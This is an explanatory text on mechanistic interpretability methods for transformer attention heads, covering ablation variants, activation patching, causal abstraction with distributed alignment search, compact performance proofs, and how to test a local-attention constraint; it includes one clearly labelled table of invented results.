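Zero ablation replaces a head's output with zeros, which may be far from anything later layers normally receive. Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over a set of texts. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that this deletes only the information that varies between the texts. A head that always adds the same vector can therefore look essential under zero ablation and irrelevant under mean ablation.

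Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on another text and averages the effects over many such replacements. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) distinguishes this from mean ablation. Suppose a component outputs 1 on half of all texts and −1 on the other half, and the next layer squares it. The result is always 1, and resampling leaves it at 1. Mean ablation replaces the output with its mean, 0, which changes the result to 0 and makes the component appear to carry important information.

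Ablation can show that a prediction depends on a component, given a particular replacement. A small effect is harder to interpret because backup heads can compensate for the ablated component. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) cites one estimate that they made up for about 70% of the loss. Ablating a head's output also doesn't isolate the effect of its attention pattern, which requires replacing the pattern while leaving the values unchanged.

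### Swapping activity between prompts

Draye and colleagues used activation patching to rank heads. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the steps with an example:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its internal activity.
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one component with the saved activity.
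4. Measure how far the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".

Both prompts are English sentences about the location of a landmark, so the experiment finds components that handle the landmark, not grammar. Replacing the Louvre prompt with an Italian sentence about the Colosseum would reveal components that track the language instead. The result depends on the pair of prompts and may not hold for other pairs.

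The direction of the swap also matters. Researchers can put activity from a corrupted prompt into a normal run to see what breaks the answer, or put normal activity into a corrupted run to see what restores it. Suppose the answer depends on two components, A and B:

| How the answer depends on A and B | Corrupting A alone | Restoring A alone |
|---|---|---|
| Needs both | Breaks the answer | Does nothing |
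| Needs either one | Does nothing | Restores the answer |

An induction head and the previous-token head it relies on are an example of the first row, and a head with a backup is an example of the second. A researcher who tests in only one direction can miss half of the relevant components.

Restoring a late component can also overstate its role. In a made-up circuit from Heimersheim and Nanda, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words to predict "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone recovers the answer because its saved activity already reflects the head's output. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) defines a finer version of patching that changes a component's output only in the input to one chosen later component. This can show whether the neuron uses the head's output directly.

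### Matching a model to an algorithm

Causal abstraction tests a whole hypothesis about how a model solves a task. For choosing between "is" and "are", the hypothesis might be that the model first works out whether the subject is singular or plural, stores the result in part of its activity, and then picks the verb. If so, copying that part from a sentence about one key into a sentence about several keys should change "are" to "is" and change nothing else. The test repeats such swaps for many pairs of sentences and counts how often the model gives the answer the hypothesis predicts.

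Researchers often don't know which part of the model's activity to swap. Distributed alignment search (DAS) addresses this by training a direction in that activity until swaps along it give the predicted answers. The search is powerful enough to give misleading results. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) cites a proof that sufficiently flexible mappings can match any network to any algorithm.

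Swaps can also put a model into states that no text would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found this to be common across many methods. Liu and Chen tested how much it matters by adding hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could switch on when an intervention produced unusual activity. With pathways that drove individual neurons outside their normal range, DAS mostly found the wrong mechanism. On a task about "he" and "she", the added pathways produced most of the effect in 81 to 100% of its successes.

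Checking whether the swapped activity looked normal did not help identify false successes. On the "he" and "she" task, two common distance measures did worse than random guessing. A better check limited each later neuron to its range on ordinary text with the same answer, then measured how much of the effect disappeared. This worked well unless the pathway kept every neuron within its normal range.

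Unmodified models gave more reassuring results. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did in one verb-agreement test, but Liu and Chen had excluded from the search the direction that probably carries the real signal.

### Proving a bound on performance

A proof can cover all the inputs in a defined set, whereas every experiment so far covers only the prompts that researchers try. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the compact-proofs method, which uses a program that takes a model's weights and an explanation of how the model works, and returns an accuracy that the model is guaranteed to reach.

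With the error bound, an explanation can lead to a guarantee. Suppose someone explains a head with an idealised pattern, and a model using that pattern gives the right answer a score at least 0.5 higher than any other. If the real pattern changes each score by at most 0.2, the lead can shrink by at most 0.4, so the real model also gets the answer right. If the scores could change by 0.3, the lead might vanish and the proof would fail, even if the real model never makes a mistake.

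Running the model on every possible input would also give a guarantee, but it requires no understanding of the model. A list of four numbers from 0 to 63 has 16.8 million possible values. The aim is a much shorter proof that still guarantees high accuracy. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tried this on one-layer models without feed-forward networks that find the largest number in a list. More faithful explanations gave better guarantees.

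The main obstacle was the small parts of the weights that the explanation didn't cover. A proof has to assume that the errors from these parts all make the result worse at once. They add up quickly, so even a correct explanation can give a weak guarantee. As far as the published examples show, no one has yet produced a useful proof of this kind for a large language model.

### A complete test of one rule

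One possible constraint is that heads in layers 10 to 20 attend only to the first token, the current token and the three tokens before it. In a model with 32 heads per layer, this constraint covers 352 heads. Sink heads and local heads would satisfy it, but an induction head would often break it.

Let u be the total weight that a row puts on forbidden tokens, and count the row as a violation if u is above a tolerance of 0.05. Deleting the forbidden tokens and rescaling the rest changes the row by 2u in total, because the forbidden tokens lose u and the allowed tokens gain u. A row with u = 0.05 therefore has e = 0.1, as in the worked example for the error bound.

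The violation rate should exclude the first five rows of each text, which cannot break the rule because every visible token is allowed. It should also be calculated separately for each head. If five heads always break the rule and the other 347 never do, the average rate is only 1.4%, but those five may be the ones that matter most to the model's output. A head with no violations in 300 independent texts could still break the rule in up to about 1% of texts, at 95% confidence.

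The next step is to enforce the constraint with a mask that blocks the forbidden tokens in all 352 heads at once. The later layers then recompute everything from the altered streams. Masking one head at a time could hide the damage because the other heads can still compensate.

The model was not trained with this mask. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires a faithful explanation to predict the effects of interventions that the model has been trained to handle. So it's worth testing the mask both before and after some fine-tuning, and comparing the fine-tuned masked model with an unmasked model fine-tuned for the same length of time.

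The test should measure both prediction loss and performance on tasks that need distant tokens, such as continuing a repeated sequence. In LongCat, for example, sharing token selections among four layers barely changed training loss but harmed retrieval.

Two random masks help to interpret the cost. Both keep the first token, because removing a sink can do great damage by itself. One keeps four other tokens chosen at random in each row. The other deletes random tokens until it has removed as much attention as the rule does, reducing the last one only partly if necessary. Here are some invented results:

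| Mask | Prediction loss | Repeated sequences continued correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.50 | 95% |
| The rule | 2.52 | 40% |
| Random, same attention removed | 2.53 | 85% |
| Random, same number of tokens kept | 3.40 | 5% |

Removing the same amount of attention at random raises loss about as much as the rule does, so the rule's small effect compared with the last row mostly reflects how little attention it removes. The results on the repeated sequences show that the model needs some of that attention.

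Testing a constraint requires several draws of any random mask and several seeds for fine-tuned models, both with and without the constraint. If the loss differs by 0.03 between ordinary training runs, an increase of 0.02 in a single pair of runs is little evidence that the constraint raises the loss. Wiegreffe and Pinter used eight seeds for a similar reason, and found that attention on some hospital records varied widely even between ordinary models.

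Researchers should also choose the layers, tolerance and tasks before testing on new material, including code, other languages and much longer texts. Length matters because five allowed tokens are 8% of a 64-token text but only 0.05% of a 10,000-token one.

To show that the rule explains anything, we still need to derive a prediction from it that could fail. With attention windows of four tokens, eleven layers can move information at most 33 positions forward. The first token can't act as a relay because it never receives information from later tokens.

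If two prompts differ only in a name 100 tokens before the end, we can replace the residual stream at the name's position, at the input to layer 10, with the one from the other prompt. With the mask in place, this cannot change the last token's stream after layer 20. If the rule describes the ordinary model, the replacement should hardly change that stream without the mask either. A large change would mean that the forbidden attention weights carry important information despite being small. The measurement has to come right after layer 20, because later layers can attend to the name directly.

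### Whether a head is the right unit

A rule for individual heads assumes that each head does a separate job. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found evidence against this in *Progress on Attention* (2025). They trained a network to imitate one attention layer of an 18-layer model using 100,000 features, each of which could combine the attention patterns of several heads. When they restricted every feature to a single head, the network needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and the features became harder to interpret.

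Some computations also seem to spread across layers. A network that reconstructed the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two separate networks. Jermyn and colleagues ask readers to treat these results as preliminary. A feature is a convenient description produced by another network, and it may not match a real part of the model. They also could not yet explain well why heads attend where they do. When they tried to rebuild attention patterns from features, about a thousand features for induction accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction.

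A rule applied to each head separately can be misleading because the heads' outputs can cancel. If two heads each give 40% of their attention to a distant token, but one adds the vector (1, 0) for it and the other adds (−1, 0), both break a rule against distant attention even though their combined effect from that token is zero. A better measure would sum what all the heads in a layer add from forbidden tokens and check the length of the total. This would also avoid penalising attention to tokens with very short value vectors, but it would still miss computations spread over several layers.

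*Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) looks for properties shared by different models. Its method starts from directions in the residual stream rather than from heads, and finds those that both vary between prompts and strongly affect the answer. It then keeps only those directions, removes them, or reverses them.

A single direction was enough for verb agreement in each of six models, from GPT-2 Small to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The score was the chance that a model favours plural verbs more after a plural subject than after a singular one, so guessing would score 0.5. Keeping only that direction gave a score of at least 0.91, and reversing it gave at most 0.10. Reversing it after "The key next to the cabinets", for example, raised the probability of "are" from 6% to 75%. Removing the direction gave at most 0.25. Losing the information should only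 reduce the model to guessing, so something left in the stream must push it toward the wrong verb.

Prompts' positions along this direction correlated between model families at 0.62 to 0.94. Some agreement is unsurprising, since all six models have to separate singular from plural before choosing a verb, and the direction appears in late layers. More interesting evidence comes from a harder task, identifying who receives the drink in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The models used small sets of directions at the second "John" and at the last token. A linear map between these two sites, taken from one model and applied to another, predicted on average 60% of the response to a swap, compared with 77% for a model's own map.

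These shared properties concern what the residual stream contains, and many different attention patterns could produce the same contents. This fits Bali and colleagues' finding that the stream was more stable than the heads when they retrained a model. Schiffman's results therefore don't support any particular rule for attention patterns. Reversing a direction could also trigger pathways that ordinary text never uses, and Liu and Chen's check on later neurons could test whether this happens.
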